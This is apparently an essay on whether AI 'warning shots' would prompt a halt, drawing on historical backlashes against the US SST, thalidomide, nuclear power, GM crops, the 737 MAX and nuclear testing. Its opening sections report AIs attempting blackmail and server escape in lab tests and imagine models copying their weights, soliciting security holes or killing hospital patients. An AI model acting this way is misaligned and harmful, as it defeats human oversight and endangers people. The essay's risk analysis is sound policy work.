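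Early misbehaviour may also look silly. In *What Is an 'AI Warning Shot'?*, Gwern compares it to a small child who coldly threatens to kill you. Adults find this funny because they know that children almost always grow up to be normal, moral people, but nobody has such experience with AI. Gwern also considers waiting for a warning shot circular, because people promise to believe in the risk once something convinces them but rarely specify what would.

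Yudkowsky and Soares discuss early warning signs in *Will there be warning shots?*, part of the online supplement to their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. By August 2025, they write, AIs had tried to blackmail their operators and escape from their servers in laboratory tests, and the world had responded with "a collective shrug". They admit that the attempts were rare, happened in contrived settings and may have been role-play. But they doubt that AIs weak enough to be safe will provide much clearer evidence, because the damage an AI does isn't proportional to how close it is to superintelligence.

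They also think AI companies can't investigate failures the way other engineers do. When a fire killed the three Apollo 1 astronauts during a launch rehearsal in 1967, NASA traced it to probable causes that included a cabin full of pure oxygen and worn wiring near a leaky coolant line. An AI company that sees strange behaviour retrains the model until the behaviour is rare, without finding out exactly what caused it.

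The contrast is a little too strong. Researchers can run an AI on the same input many times and change one detail at a time, which nobody can do with a burnt spacecraft. They can also set traps to see whether the behaviour recurs. These methods can rule out some innocent explanations, even if they don't reveal the AI's ultimate goals. Some behaviour would also be hard to explain away, such as coded messages in which an AI asks an employee to add a security hole that would let it copy itself out.

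### An AI-assisted pandemic

A pandemic that somebody started with the help of AI might not lead anyone to stop an AI. This is despite the fact that it would be terrifying, sudden and global, and seems like a warning that nobody could ignore.

After a biological attack, investigators would first have to show that AI was involved. They still disagree about the origins of COVID-19 and the 1918 influenza, and a pathogen may carry no sign that an AI helped design it. An AI company might have records of the conversations, but it may keep them for long only if its filters flagged them as dangerous, in which case it might have prevented the attack. A careful attacker could also spread the work over several accounts, or run a model on their own computer, which would leave the company no records.

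Even if investigators proved that an AI had helped with an attack, many people would blame the attacker. Yudkowsky and Soares imagine AI companies arguing that the real danger was AI in the wrong hands, and that they must quickly build a better AI to defend against pandemics. If the attacker had tricked the model into helping, the companies could say that a smarter model would have noticed. These arguments are self-serving but not absurd. Obeying a murderer shows that an AI is dangerous, but not necessarily that it has goals of its own. Restricting who can use the AI would be a sensible response, but it would do nothing about a misaligned AI working inside the company.

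The pandemic could also leave governments less able to act. Officials would be busy with hospitals, supplies and public order, while AI research might continue at nearly its old speed. Governments would then take longer to respond, but the point of no return would come at about the same time. AI would probably also help find a vaccine, which would make it more popular.

COVID-19 gives some support to this pessimism. It caused between 15 and 35 million excess deaths, and many experts thought it at least possible that the virus came from a laboratory accident. Yet Yudkowsky and Soares point out that research that makes viruses more dangerous continued with few restrictions around the world as of August 2025, although the United States seemed inclined to stop funding it. They add that the issue had become more political and perhaps harder to solve. An attack with a proven link to AI would be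 a clearer case than COVID-19, but people would probably be just as confused in the first months.

A disaster that a misaligned AI caused by itself could also be confusing. Holly Elmore, who founded the campaign group PauseAI US, imagines an AI that kills several thousand intensive care patients in different hospitals. One hospital blames a power cut, another blames a faulty update, and a family suspects murder. By the time investigators find the cause, most people have lost interest. In the AI Futures Project's scenario, just four hospital deaths provoke a quick reaction, and the developer soon finds the cause. The public reaction may depend less on the number of deaths than on how soon someone can explain them convincingly.

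### Getting used to danger

Repeated incidents might make the cause clearer, but they could also make people less afraid. Gwern calls this the "normalization of deviance". When a small failure hurts nobody, people conclude that the danger was exaggerated and then accept a slightly worse failure. Gwern thinks this happened with Bing's Sydney, when people turned its threats into jokes, songs and memes.

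The sociologist Diane Vaughan introduced the phrase in *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996), her study of why NASA launched the space shuttle Challenger on 28 January 1986. The shuttle broke apart 73 seconds after lift-off, and all seven people aboard died. Hot gas had escaped through a joint in one of the booster rockets because the joint's rubber seals, known as O-rings, failed.

Engineers first found hot-gas damage to an O-ring after a flight in November 1981. The design wasn't supposed to allow any. They studied the damage, decided that the safety margin and the second seal behind the first were enough, and kept flying. When they found more damage on later flights, they had a precedent for accepting it.

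The night before the Challenger launch, forecasters expected freezing weather. Engineers at Morton Thiokol, which made the boosters, advised against launching below 53°F (12°C), the temperature on the coldest earlier flight. NASA managers challenged the engineers' evidence, and Thiokol's managers withdrew the advice.

Gwern stresses that people have incentives to ignore warnings, but Vaughan found that the engineers and managers had mostly followed the rules. They investigated the damage and recorded why they thought the risk acceptable. If she is right, honest staff and careful procedures are not enough to prevent habituation at an AI company. A safety team could explain every incident in a well-written report and still approve a series of models that it would have rejected two years earlier.

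The 24 shuttle flights that returned safely before the Challenger disaster did not show that the shuttle was safe. If each flight had a 12 percent chance of disaster, 24 safe flights in a row would still happen about one time in 20. Challenger also launched in colder weather than any of those flights, so they were a poor guide to what would happen that day. Similarly, the record of harmless AI models is a poor guide to how a new model will behave, because the new model has abilities they lacked.

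The opposing view is that incidents have a cumulative effect. One strange event may be a fluke, but ten at different companies are hard to blame on one bad test or one careless engineer. As incidents recur, journalists and legislators learn what to ask, and people discover that others share their worries.

Both effects could occur at once, in different people. Before the 1986 Challenger disaster, NASA and its contractors knew about the damaged seals and had grown used to them, while the public had hardly heard of them. After the disaster, NASA grounded the shuttles for 32 months. With AI, regular exposure to incidents could calm the people in charge while each new story alarmed everyone else. The Oversight Committee and the public are divided in roughly this way in AI 2027's race ending. Publicity might help most if it brought in decision-makers who had not spent years explaining the earlier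 incidents.

### Knowing beforehand what to do

Elmore thinks a shock changes people's minds only if they already have most of the picture. She gives the example of her own reaction to ChatGPT. She had long thought about what it would mean for a computer to use language like a person, and when she saw it happen, she left her job in another field and started campaigning for a pause. She compares this preparation to setting up a row of dominoes before the first one falls. She would teach the public a general view of AI risk instead of particular scenarios, because people take scenarios for predictions and then fail to recognize a disaster that looks different.

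Her example shows how preparation can work, but not that it is always necessary. She was unusually well informed, and many people fear new things without having a theory about them.

Yudkowsky and Soares argue that a superintelligence would give no warning shots, because by the time it acts it has already won. Any disaster that served as a warning would therefore have to come from a much weaker AI, and officials would see the connection to superintelligence only if they were already worried about it. They cite the American invasion of Iraq after the attacks of 11 September 2001 as a precedent. Iraq's government was largely unconnected to the attacks, but some American officials already wanted to overthrow it and took the opportunity. Political scientists who study policy windows, the short periods when major change becomes possible, also find that ready-made proposals have an advantage.

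The Iraq example should also worry people who want a halt. Officials used a plan they already had, even though it fitted the event badly, and AI companies and defence ministries will have plans ready too.

The argument is stronger for lasting regulation than for an emergency stop. An international ban needs definitions, inspections and the agreement of rivals, which take more than a fortnight to work out. Switching off one AI mainly needs someone with the authority and will to do it. Manufacturers sometimes recall products quickly without a new theory of product safety, and NASA grounded its shuttles without a prior campaign for doing so.

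Some people are trying to prepare governments for less dramatic warning signs. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Q&A* on loss of control describes a framework with five levels of severity, meant to help policymakers recognize when to pause, take stock and intervene before the risk grows. Agreed levels could speed up the response, because officials wouldn't first have to argue over whether an event mattered. But the framework is only advisory, and a "calibrated intervention" could be much less than a halt. *Preparing for a warning shot* describes such work as neglected, especially for ambiguous events, which seem the most likely kind.

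### When fear speeds up the race

An event that shows how dangerous an AI is will often also show how powerful it is, and governments that fear one another may respond by wanting more of that power. When the Soviet Union launched Sputnik in October 1957, Americans were frightened, and the United States responded by trying to catch up. Within a year Congress was spending heavily on science education, and by 1959 the National Science Foundation's budget had tripled.

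According to the "valley of doom" argument, greater understanding by the US government is dangerous at first and becomes helpful only later.

| What the government believes | What it is likely to do |
|---|---|
| AI is useful but causes trouble | Slow it down, if enough voters worry about jobs, children or fraud |
| Advanced AI could give one country a decisive advantage | Race to build it first |
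| Superintelligence would threaten every country, including the one that built it | Seek a treaty or stop companies at home |

In the middle row, officials see China as the threat instead of the AI, and national security concerns override the ordinary complaints that might otherwise have slowed the companies. A warning shot could move a government from the first row to the middle row and no further. On this view, a warning shot that only partly convinces the White House may be worse than one that doesn't convince it at all.

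Nobody has measured this valley, and it may not be inevitable. Security arguments don't always win. In parts of the United States, economic worries defeated the attempt to treat COVID-19 as an emergency that justified almost anything. The United States and the Soviet Union also agreed in 1972 to limit their missile defences because each saw an advantage in restraint. The valley appears only if officials understand how powerful AI is before they understand that they might not control it. They could learn both at once from an AI that disobeyed its own government, whereas an impressive cyberattack by a foreign power would mostly show them that AI is powerful.

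The kind of event also matters because different people find different things frightening. AI safety researchers would be very alarmed by a model that copied its own weights to an outside server, since one copy can become thousands that nobody can switch off. Security officials might see the same event as an odd fault that the company had caught and fixed. They would probably worry more about an AI that designed a new weapon, broke into a power grid or suddenly made one army's drones far better than another's. But tighter security and more military AI would seem more obvious responses to those events than stopping a misaligned system.

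Part of this difference may come from what officials have learned to expect. Suppose the President's intelligence briefing listed three signs that a company was losing control of its AI, one of them an attempt to copy its weights. If a second briefing six months later reported two of those signs, including a copying attempt, the attempt would look much less like a technical fault. Researchers would have to persuade the intelligence agencies to adopt the list before any of the signs appeared.

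## Technologies that public backlash stopped or restricted

Governments have stopped or restricted several technologies after a public outcry. The outcry didn't necessarily cause these decisions, since a technology may already have been losing money or a regulator may have been about to act anyway. In five well-documented cases, the decisions varied widely in how long they took and how much they restricted.

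| Technology | Trigger | Response lag | Who had the power to act | What stopped | What carried on |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| US supersonic airliner | Organized campaign from March 1967 | 4 years | Congress, through its votes on funding | The aircraft | Concorde, the Soviet Tu-144, American research |
| Thalidomide (US drug law) | Newspaper report, July 1962 | 87 days | Congress and the President | Approval of new drugs without proof that they work | Sale of most existing drugs |
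| Nuclear power, Germany | Fukushima accident, March 2011 | 4 days for the first reactors, 12 years for the last | Federal and state governments | All reactors, in stages | Nine of 17 reactors after the first shutdowns |
| Nuclear power, US | Three Mile Island accident, March 1979 | No general shutdown | Nuclear Regulatory Commission | New operating licences, for about a year | Most existing reactors |
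| Genetically modified crops, EU | First large soya shipments, autumn 1996 | About 2 years | National governments, voting on each product | New approvals, until 2004 | Crops already approved, imported animal feed |
| Boeing 737 MAX | Crashes in October 2018 and March 2019 | 135 days from the first crash, 3 from the second | Aviation regulators | Passenger flights, for 20 months in the US | Production, until January 2020 |

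### The American supersonic airliner

In June 1963 President Kennedy committed the US government to building a supersonic transport (SST), an airliner that would fly faster than sound. Britain and France were already developing one, Concorde, and Pan American World Airways had decided to order six. Kennedy told Congress that the government might be justified in ending the project if the engineering proved too hard, the aircraft would lose money, or people would not put up with its sonic boom. They would hear this loud bang along a strip tens of miles wide under the aircraft's supersonic route.

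*The Supersonic Transport*, a chapter of *Advice and Dissent* (1974) by the physicists Joel Primack and Frank von Hippel, describes how all three problems arose. The design grew from 350,000 to 750,000 pounds, which made the expected sonic boom louder. In 1964 the government exposed Oklahoma City to eight booms a day for five months. More than 15,000 people complained, and only 73 percent of residents polled thought they could learn to tolerate the noise, although the test booms were weaker than the final design's would have been. President Nixon ordered two reviews in 1969. Both were unfavourable, and one recommended cancelling the project. Nixon went ahead because he wanted the United States to keep leading the world in air transport, and his administration tried to keep the reviews secret.

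William Shurcliff, a physicist who campaigned against the project in his spare time, had co-founded the Citizens League Against the Sonic Boom in March 1967. The league grew to about 4,000 members, and newspapers widely reprinted his maps of the "bang zones" where people would regularly hear the aircraft. In 1970 environmental groups formed a larger coalition and made the SST an issue in that year's congressional elections.

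Congress approved money for the supersonic transport by a wide margin in 1969. In 1970 the House approved it by only 176 votes to 172, and the Senate rejected it in December. In March 1971 the House also turned against the project, by 215 to 204 in a roll-call vote, according to NZPA-Reuter's *U.S. supersonic project set-back*. On 24 March the Senate voted 51 to 46 against restoring $134 million for two prototypes, according to the League of Conservation Voters' record. *Time*'s *How the SST Died* reported that Nixon had telephoned a wavering senator. The House briefly revived the project in May, but the Senate refused again. By then Boeing had laid off more than 5,000 workers and broken up its design team.

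The vote against the U.S. supersonic transport (SST) is good evidence that fear of a foreign rival doesn't always save a project, since Concorde and the Soviet Tu-144 were both flying by then. Horwitch (1982), in *The Role of the Concorde Threat in the U.S. SST Program*, calls this perhaps the first time that arguments from prestige and rivalry failed to save such a government project. The same arguments had kept the program going through the 1960s, when technical trouble or poor economics might otherwise have ended it.

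But Horwitch also found that most senior American officials never took Concorde very seriously. Robert McNamara, the defence secretary who chaired the main advisory committee, thought a better American aircraft could arrive later and still win. In 1969 Paul Volcker, then at the Treasury, judged that Concorde posed no serious threat to American leadership. Congress therefore gave up a race that many government experts thought Concorde was losing. Officials who believe that advanced AI would give China a decisive military advantage would find it much harder to give up the AI race.

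Historians disagree about how much the cost mattered. Suisman, in *The Great Boomdoggle*, considers the sonic boom the key to the opposition's victory. Primack and von Hippel think that noise and pollution brought the SST to national attention, but that Congress withdrew its support mainly because it had better uses for the money. Fifteen prominent economists, from Milton Friedman to John Kenneth Galbraith, had published statements against the project. Concorde's later record suggests they were right about the market. The plane used three and a half times as much fuel per passenger-mile as a Boeing 747, according to *The Other SSTs* in *Invention & Technology*. Only two airlines bought it, and each took seven aircraft.

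Public backlash seems to have ended the American SST in 1971, years before its poor economics would have, though the strong financial case against it helped. The Stanford Research Institute had found no economic justification for the project before Kennedy announced it, and three administrations paid for it anyway. Britain and France also kept building Concorde as the costs rose. Without the campaign, the American SST would probably have reached the prototype stage and then failed to find enough buyers.

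Opponents could also stop the SST by defeating a spending bill, because the project depended on public money. Critics of AI lack this advantage. To stop a privately funded AI company, Congress would have to pass a new law, probably with the President's signature.

Congress also had no power over foreign aircraft programmes, so an American backlash could stop only the American aircraft. Concorde carried passengers from 1976 to 2003, though American rules against sonic booms kept it subsonic over land. The Press (1971), a New Zealand newspaper, quoted the *New York Times* as saying that the Soviet Union could ignore its own public opinion. Research also continued in the United States. NASA's *Supersonic Cruise Technology* describes a programme that ran from 1971 to 1981, to which manufacturers contributed their own staff and money.

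### Thalidomide and the 1962 drug law

The German company Grünenthal began selling thalidomide as a sedative in 1957, and many pregnant women took it for morning sickness. The drug harmed about 10,000 babies worldwide, many of whom were born with severely shortened arms or legs. The paediatrician Widukind Lenz warned the company in mid-November 1961, and it withdrew the drug in West Germany less than two weeks later, after a newspaper reported his suspicions. Companies in some other countries kept selling it for months.

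Thalidomide never went on general sale in the United States. Frances Kelsey, who reviewed the application at the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), repeatedly asked the manufacturer for better evidence of safety. Meanwhile, the manufacturer gave the drug to more than 1,000 American doctors for what it called clinical trials. On 15 July 1962 the *Washington Post* reported how Kelsey had kept it off the market, and the story caused an outcry over how close the country had come to a much larger disaster.

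Senator Estes Kefauver already had a drug bill. He had been investigating the industry since 1959, mainly because of high prices, but a Senate committee had weakened his bill that June. After the *Post*'s report, Congress strengthened the bill and passed it, with no votes against it in the Senate. Kennedy signed it on 10 October, 87 days after the story.

The law required companies to prove that a new drug was effective as well as safe. It also ended a rule that let a drug go on sale if the FDA didn't object in time. The final law left out Kefauver's proposals to lower prices by weakening drug patents. Most medicines already on sale stayed on the market while the FDA slowly reviewed whether they worked, and the law made no difference to thalidomide itself, which companies had already withdrawn from most markets. A comparable AI law would mainly affect models released after it passed.

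The drug industry had resisted these requirements, so economic incentives are very unlikely to have produced them. The timing also suggests that the outcry mattered a great deal, because Congress had been weakening the bill a few weeks earlier. But Kefauver's earlier work largely determined what the law said. Although the problem with thalidomide was safety, the law's best-known requirement was proof of effectiveness, which was already in his bill.

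Kelsey had stopped thalidomide before the public knew about it. Existing law let her delay approval while the evidence of safety was inadequate, so she didn't have to prove that the drug harmed babies. If she had approved it in 1960, even a strong public reaction would have come too late for American families. If an AI company needed a licence to use a model internally, an official could likewise refuse the licence without waiting for a warning shot.

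### Nuclear power after Fukushima and Three Mile Island

On 11 March 2011 an earthquake and tsunami caused meltdowns at Japan's Fukushima nuclear plant. On 15 March the German chancellor, Angela Merkel, announced that the country's seven oldest reactors would close for three months. An eighth, already out of service, also stayed shut. That summer parliament voted to close the other nine in stages by the end of 2022. The government kept the last three open until 15 April 2023 because of the energy crisis after Russia invaded Ukraine.

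The government made the first decision very quickly, partly because it could use a clause in its existing nuclear law. A court later ruled that one of the shutdown orders was unlawful because officials hadn't properly consulted the reactors' owner, but the reactors never reopened.

German activists had campaigned against nuclear power since the 1970s. *Resisted Technological Temptation* (2023), a case study by Jeffrey Heninger for AI Impacts, which researches the future of AI, traces the movement to local opposition to a planned plant at Wyhl. The movement grew into national organizations and helped create the Green Party. No reactor construction began after 1982, and a government that included the Greens later agreed to a gradual phase-out. Merkel's government extended the reactors' lives in 2010, a few months before Fukushima. Her decision after the accident therefore quickly returned Germany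 to an older policy that many voters and officials already understood.

Germany probably wouldn't have closed its reactors in 2011 for economic reasons alone, because they were already built and relatively cheap to run. Heninger cites an estimate that closing half of them cost $1.6 billion a year in extra operating costs and $1.8 billion in climate damage, compared with $0.2 billion a year in benefits from less nuclear waste and a lower risk of accidents. It also attributes 1,100 extra deaths a year to air pollution from the plants that replaced the reactors. Politicians accepted these harms even though Fukushima had revealed little about the safety of German reactors, which faced no comparable tsunami risk.

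The United States reacted quite differently to its own accident. On 28 March 1979 a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted down. About 60 percent of Americans had favoured building more nuclear plants and 30 percent had opposed it, but immediately after the accident the country was evenly divided, according to *Lessons from Three Mile Island for AI Warning Shots*, an essay from a Stanford student fellowship. The news coverage was intense, and *The China Syndrome*, a film about a nuclear accident and a cover-up, had opened less than two weeks before the accident. President Carter appointed a commission, and the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) stopped issuing new operating licences for about a year.

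But American reactor orders had peaked in 1973, six years before the Three Mile Island accident. After 1978, utilities placed no new orders for decades, and they eventually cancelled every reactor ordered after 1974. They had overestimated growth in electricity demand, and construction had become much more expensive. Heninger reports that reactors begun in the late 1970s took 2.4 times as long to build and cost nine times as much as those begun in the 1960s. The accident made the industry's problems worse, but it can't have caused a decline that had begun years before.

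It is unclear whether backlash or economics ended the construction of new nuclear plants, because each affected the other. Local protesters had been blocking plants since the early 1960s, and tighter safety rules, sometimes introduced while a plant was under construction, helped raise the cost. Heninger is unsure whether activists pursued this as a strategy or whether the NRC had little reason to care about getting plants built. If public pressure produced many of the rules, backlash did help end new construction, but it did so by raising costs over many years, without any decision to stop building.

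Existing reactors mostly kept running. Even the undamaged reactor at Three Mile Island reopened in 1985 and operated until 2019, and in 2024 Microsoft agreed to a deal to restart it by 2028 to power data centres (Undark, *Irony of Powering AI on Atomic Energy*, 2024). Technology firms are now among the main backers of a nuclear revival in the United States, according to the Carnegie Endowment. Public fear of a technology may therefore fade while its equipment is still usable, leaving opponents with less support.

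CNAS (2025), a Washington think tank, cites Three Mile Island to warn that an AI disaster could turn the public against AI and cause the United States to lose its lead. Public opinion changed quickly after the accident, but the accident did not stop the nuclear industry by itself.

Organization may explain part of the difference between countries, since the accidents were visible everywhere but only some opponents had a way to turn alarm into a binding decision. *Lessons from Three Mile Island for AI Warning Shots* notes that nuclear power had similar public support in France, but opponents there had no broad coalition or political party behind them and failed to stop construction. In Italy, voters backed the anti-nuclear side in a referendum after the Chernobyl disaster of 1986, and the country had closed all four of its plants by 1990.

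### Genetically modified crops in Europe

Europe restricted genetically modified (GM) crops even though they had not been involved in any disaster. The first large shipments of American GM soya arrived in autumn 1996. A few months earlier, the British government had admitted that mad cow disease had probably infected people, after years of telling the public that beef was safe. Environmental groups campaigned against the new crops, and by 1999 several large supermarket chains were removing GM ingredients from their own-brand products.

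The European Union approved its last GM crops of the decade in 1998. In June 1999 five governments, including France and Italy, declared they would block further approvals until the EU had stricter rules for labelling and tracing GM products. They could do this because approvals needed broad support from the member states. Nobody passed a law to ban new crops, so people usually call the halt a "de facto moratorium". It ended in May 2004, when the European Commission allowed imports of a type of GM sweetcorn.

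Throughout this period, Spanish farmers kept growing GM maize that the EU had already approved, and European farmers fed imported GM soya to their animals. The United States, Canada and Argentina complained to the World Trade Organization (WTO) in 2003. A WTO panel ruled in 2006 that the EU had unduly delayed approvals, but the ruling did little to increase the growing of GM crops in Europe. Most EU countries have since used a 2015 law to ban growing them in some or all of their territory.

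Economic interests made it easier for Europe to restrict GM crops. Europe grew little soya or cotton, two of the main GM crops, so its farmers gave up less than American farmers would have. The delay in approvals also protected some of them from imports. But these interests existed before 1998, when the EU was still approving GM crops, and they don't explain why supermarkets removed GM ingredients from products that were selling well. Public hostility looks like the more important cause.

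The exception for animal feed shows the limits of that hostility. Governments restricted the GM products that shoppers noticed but allowed GM feed, which livestock farmers depended on. Replacing imported soya would have been expensive for those farmers, and shoppers rarely saw GM feed mentioned on meat packaging.

### The Boeing 737 MAX

On 29 October 2018 a new Boeing 737 MAX crashed into the sea off Indonesia, killing all 189 people on board. A faulty sensor had caused software called MCAS to push the aircraft's nose down repeatedly. Boeing had designed MCAS to make the MAX handle like earlier 737s, but it hadn't told most pilots that the software existed.

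The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) let the aircraft keep flying and ordered airlines to give pilots instructions for dealing with the fault while Boeing worked on a software change. In December the FAA estimated that without a fix, the fleet might suffer about 15 more fatal crashes over its lifetime, but officials still expected the instructions to keep the risk acceptable until the new software was ready. The Indonesian airline was also easy to blame, because its mechanics had failed to repair a problem that had appeared on earlier flights.

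On 10 March 2019 a second MAX crashed, this time in Ethiopia, killing 157 people. China grounded the aircraft the next day, and the European Union followed on 12 March. That evening the FAA said it still saw no basis for a grounding. On 13 March, a few hours after Canada grounded the MAX, the FAA did too, citing satellite data and crash-site evidence linking the two accidents. Boeing kept producing the MAX until January 2020 and lost billions of dollars because of the grounding. American regulators let the aircraft fly again in November 2020, after Boeing had changed the software.

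The economic reasons against grounding the MAX were clearer than those against restriction in any of the other cases. Airlines needed the aircraft, and Boeing had thousands on order. Public fear probably hurried the regulators, since passengers were asking whether they would have to fly on a MAX. But two similar crashes within five months were a good technical reason to ground it, and regulators might have done so even if the public had stayed calm. The second crash made it much harder to blame one airline's mechanics or one crew instead of the aircraft's design.

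The FAA's hesitation also mattered less because other governments could close their own airspace to the aircraft, which left the FAA increasingly isolated. Those governments would have less power over an AI that an American company used only inside its own data centres.

### Research on technological restraint

People may underestimate how often development of a technology stops, because they remember the technologies that somebody built. The legal scholar Matthijs Maas collected examples in *Paths Untaken* (2022), including radiological weapons, nuclear-powered aircraft and a Soviet version of the internet. He also notes that countries started or considered 31 to 38 nuclear weapons programmes, most of which ended without a bomb. Maas has since described a list of about 160 candidate cases of delay, restraint or abandonment, many of which still need investigation.

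The length of that list is weak evidence for the power of public backlash, because Maas attributes many of the cases to high costs, quarrels between officials or early decisions to spend money elsewhere. He finds only a few in which worries about risk, treaty obligations, a country's reputation or public pressure seem to have been the real reason. Some of his explanations are also disputable. For example, he suggests that early electric cars lost partly because buyers considered petrol cars more masculine, but poor batteries could also explain much of their decline.

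Maas still thinks the record should make people less pessimistic about restraint, though he doesn't expect restraining AI to be easy. Several abandoned technologies required years of expensive work before they produced anything useful, and a single institution often controlled them. AI companies, by contrast, can sell each new model while they work on the next, and many companies and countries are developing AI at once. The concentrated control that Maas describes might partly return if only a few companies could afford the most powerful systems, but those companies would still be under pressure to earn money from them.

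Heninger's study of nuclear power is part of a narrower AI Impacts project, which looks for cases where somebody could have gained a lot from a technology but held back because of harm to others. *Incentivized technologies not pursued* lists three cases that the group has investigated: nuclear power, geoengineering, and vaccine trials that deliberately infect volunteers. It lists GM crops only among the plausible cases that the group hasn't yet studied.

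The potential value was enormous in all three cases, but it isn't clear who could have captured it. A vaccine that arrives a month earlier may save thousands of lives without earning its manufacturer much more money. AI Impacts' *What stops valuable technologies from being pursued?* calls this the biggest reason to doubt that the cases show strong resistance to temptation. It predicts that AI developers will capture the benefits of their technology more easily, which would give them a stronger reason to resist a halt.

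The same essay finds that regulators can withstand strong economic pressure because they get blamed for approving something harmful but get little credit for approving something that goes well. It also finds that limits on use often slow development, since companies learn to build cheaper and better reactors by building more of them. This effect may be weak for AI, because companies can also improve their models by deploying them internally. Inspectors would also find a ban on AI harder to enforce than one on nuclear plants, because a half-built plant is obvious, while a data centre training a dangerous AI can look much like one updating a search engine.

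Some newer research examines whether a government that decides to stop a technology would still be able to. *Technology Speed Limits* (2026) presents an economic model in which society learns about a technology's dangers partly by developing it and partly by waiting, and can't undo what it has already developed. Moving more slowly at first is valuable because it preserves the option of stopping later. Regulators had this option with the 737 MAX because a grounded aircraft doesn't fly unless someone operates it.

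*The Closing Window* (2026) warns that governments could lose the ability to restrain AI even if they widely agree that they should. The number of AI chips in smaller countries is growing quickly, and companies are trying to automate AI research, which could lead directly to systems that nobody can restrain. Nobody knows how many chips, in how many countries, would make restraint impossible. Advocates of restraint may not have as much time as opponents of the SST, who could spend four years persuading Congress because the aircraft was still unfinished.

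Partial restrictions may also help less with AI than with nuclear power. If two nuclear plants are roughly twice as dangerous as one, each plant a country closes reduces the danger, even if its neighbours keep theirs. AI Impacts points out that a single powerful AI could endanger the whole world, so rules as effective as those on nuclear power might not be enough.

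## Technologies that continued despite public alarm

In four other cases the public was very alarmed, but most of what alarmed people continued. Nuclear tests and nuclear arsenals drew protests for decades. Leaked documents exposed the surveillance programmes of the US National Security Agency (NSA) and Facebook's research into how its products affected teenagers.

### Nuclear weapons testing

On 1 March 1954 the United States tested a hydrogen bomb, code-named Castle Bravo, at Bikini Atoll in the Pacific. Its designers expected a yield of 6 or 7 megatons, but it reached 15. Radioactive fallout spread over 7,000 square miles and reached islanders, American servicemen and the crew of a Japanese fishing boat, the Lucky Dragon, according to Los Alamos National Laboratory's *66 years ago*. One of the fishermen died that September.

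Within weeks, India's prime minister, Jawaharlal Nehru, called for a "standstill agreement" on testing. The United States carried out the remaining Castle tests anyway, and by 1958 it had exploded 67 nuclear weapons in the Pacific, according to Brookings' *Castle Bravo*. The Atomic Energy Commission denied that fallout harmed anyone's health, although its own studies raised questions about radioactive strontium in food. *The Making of the Limited Test Ban Treaty, 1958-1963* (Burr and Montford, 2003) cites a later government study that tentatively concluded that fallout may have caused more than 11,000 cancer deaths in the United States.

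President Eisenhower worried about the reaction abroad. "Everybody seems to think that we're skunks, saber-rattlers and warmongers," he told his advisers in May 1954. But he was reluctant to overrule the commission, and nothing changed until the Soviet Union announced in March 1958 that it would stop testing. The United States, Britain and the Soviet Union then agreed to a moratorium from 31 October, four years and eight months after Castle Bravo. They hurried to finish their tests before it began, so they set off 116 explosions in 1958, more than twice as many as in 1957.

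The voluntary moratorium paused nuclear testing for almost three years but did not end it. The Soviet Union resumed testing on 1 September 1961, during a crisis over Berlin, and the United States followed two weeks later. In 1962 the nuclear powers carried out 178 tests, still the record for a single year.

Negotiators had been trying to ban all nuclear tests permanently, but they couldn't agree on how to check for cheating. An underground explosion can look like an earthquake on a seismometer, so the Americans wanted to inspect suspicious sites. President Kennedy was willing to accept as few as five or six inspections a year. The Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, offered two or three, then refused any because he thought the inspectors would be spies. A ban on tests in the atmosphere, under water and in space needed no inspectors, because other countries could detect such tests from a distance.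 Once both sides settled for this partial ban in July 1963, they wrote the treaty in ten days. It took effect on 10 October, more than nine and a half years after Castle Bravo.

Kennedy also needed the support of his own military leaders, who could have sunk the treaty in the Senate. Kimball and Boese (2003), in *Limited Test Ban Treaty Turns 50*, describe what he gave them in return: a promise of "comprehensive and aggressive underground testing" and more money for the weapons laboratories. The yearly counts in the Arms Control Association's *The Nuclear Testing Tally* suggest that he kept it. All countries together carried out

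- 546 tests in the ten years from 1954 to 1963;
- 626 tests in the ten years from 1964 to 1973.

The world's stockpile of nuclear warheads grew from more than 30,000 in 1963 to more than 70,000 in the mid-1980s. It has since fallen to about 12,187, according to Kristensen, Korda and colleagues (2026).

The treaty did greatly reduce the fallout that had frightened people, although France and China kept testing in the atmosphere until 1974 and 1980. It may also have slowed the spread of nuclear weapons by making tests more expensive, as the historian Richard Rhodes argues in a passage quoted by the Nuclear Museum. But Kimball and Boese think it weakened public pressure for further agreements by removing the most visible and offensive part of the arms race. Diplomats didn't complete a treaty banning all nuclear tests until 1996, and it still hasn't come into force.

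The restriction on visible tests has also proved more durable. The United States has not tested a nuclear weapon since 1992, but President Trump ordered a resumption in October 2025. In February 2026 a State Department official defended the order and said it didn't mean a return to huge explosions in the atmosphere (Tandon, *US says will match alleged Chinese low-yield nuclear tests*, 2026). By late March officials still had not decided what a testing programme would look like (Reuters, *State Dept*, 2026).

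Public anger wasn't the only reason for the 1963 treaty. Kennedy also wanted to stop other countries, especially China, from getting the bomb, and the Cuban missile crisis of October 1962 had frightened both governments. The outcry over fallout better explains which tests they gave up than why they signed. An AI company would make a similar concession if it stopped selling a dangerous model but kept using it for research.

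### The nuclear freeze movement

In 1980 the defence researcher Randall Forsberg proposed that the United States and the Soviet Union both stop testing, producing and deploying nuclear weapons. Peace groups had been calling for the United States to stop by itself, but Forsberg thought most Americans would support a freeze if it applied to both countries. Wittner's *The Nuclear Freeze and Its Impact* reports that polls in 1983 found an average of 72 percent in favour and 20 percent against.

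On 12 June 1982 nearly a million people demonstrated in New York against the nuclear arms race, in what was the largest political rally in American history up to then. That autumn about a third of the American electorate could vote on a nuclear freeze, and it won in nine of the ten states that held a referendum. President Reagan claimed that "foreign agents" had helped instigate the campaign, but the FBI found no evidence that the Soviet Union directed it.

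The House of Representatives rejected a nuclear freeze resolution by two votes in August 1982, then passed one by 278 to 149 in May 1983. But the resolution only called on the President to negotiate a freeze, and three weeks later the House voted to release money for testing the MX, a new missile with ten warheads. The Senate rejected the freeze that October. New American missiles arrived in Europe in November, and Reagan won 49 states in the 1984 election against an opponent whose party supported the freeze.

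The movement therefore failed to get a freeze when it was at its strongest. Historians still disagree about whether it helped produce later arms control treaties. Wittner, who thinks it did, points out that Reagan began saying publicly that "a nuclear war cannot be won and must never be fought" in April 1982, soon after senators introduced a freeze resolution. In 1983 Reagan told his secretary of state that if arms control remained an issue, he might propose eliminating all nuclear weapons. Mikhail Gorbachev, who became Soviet leader in 1985, often met Western campaigners and credited antiwar movements with influencing his thinking.

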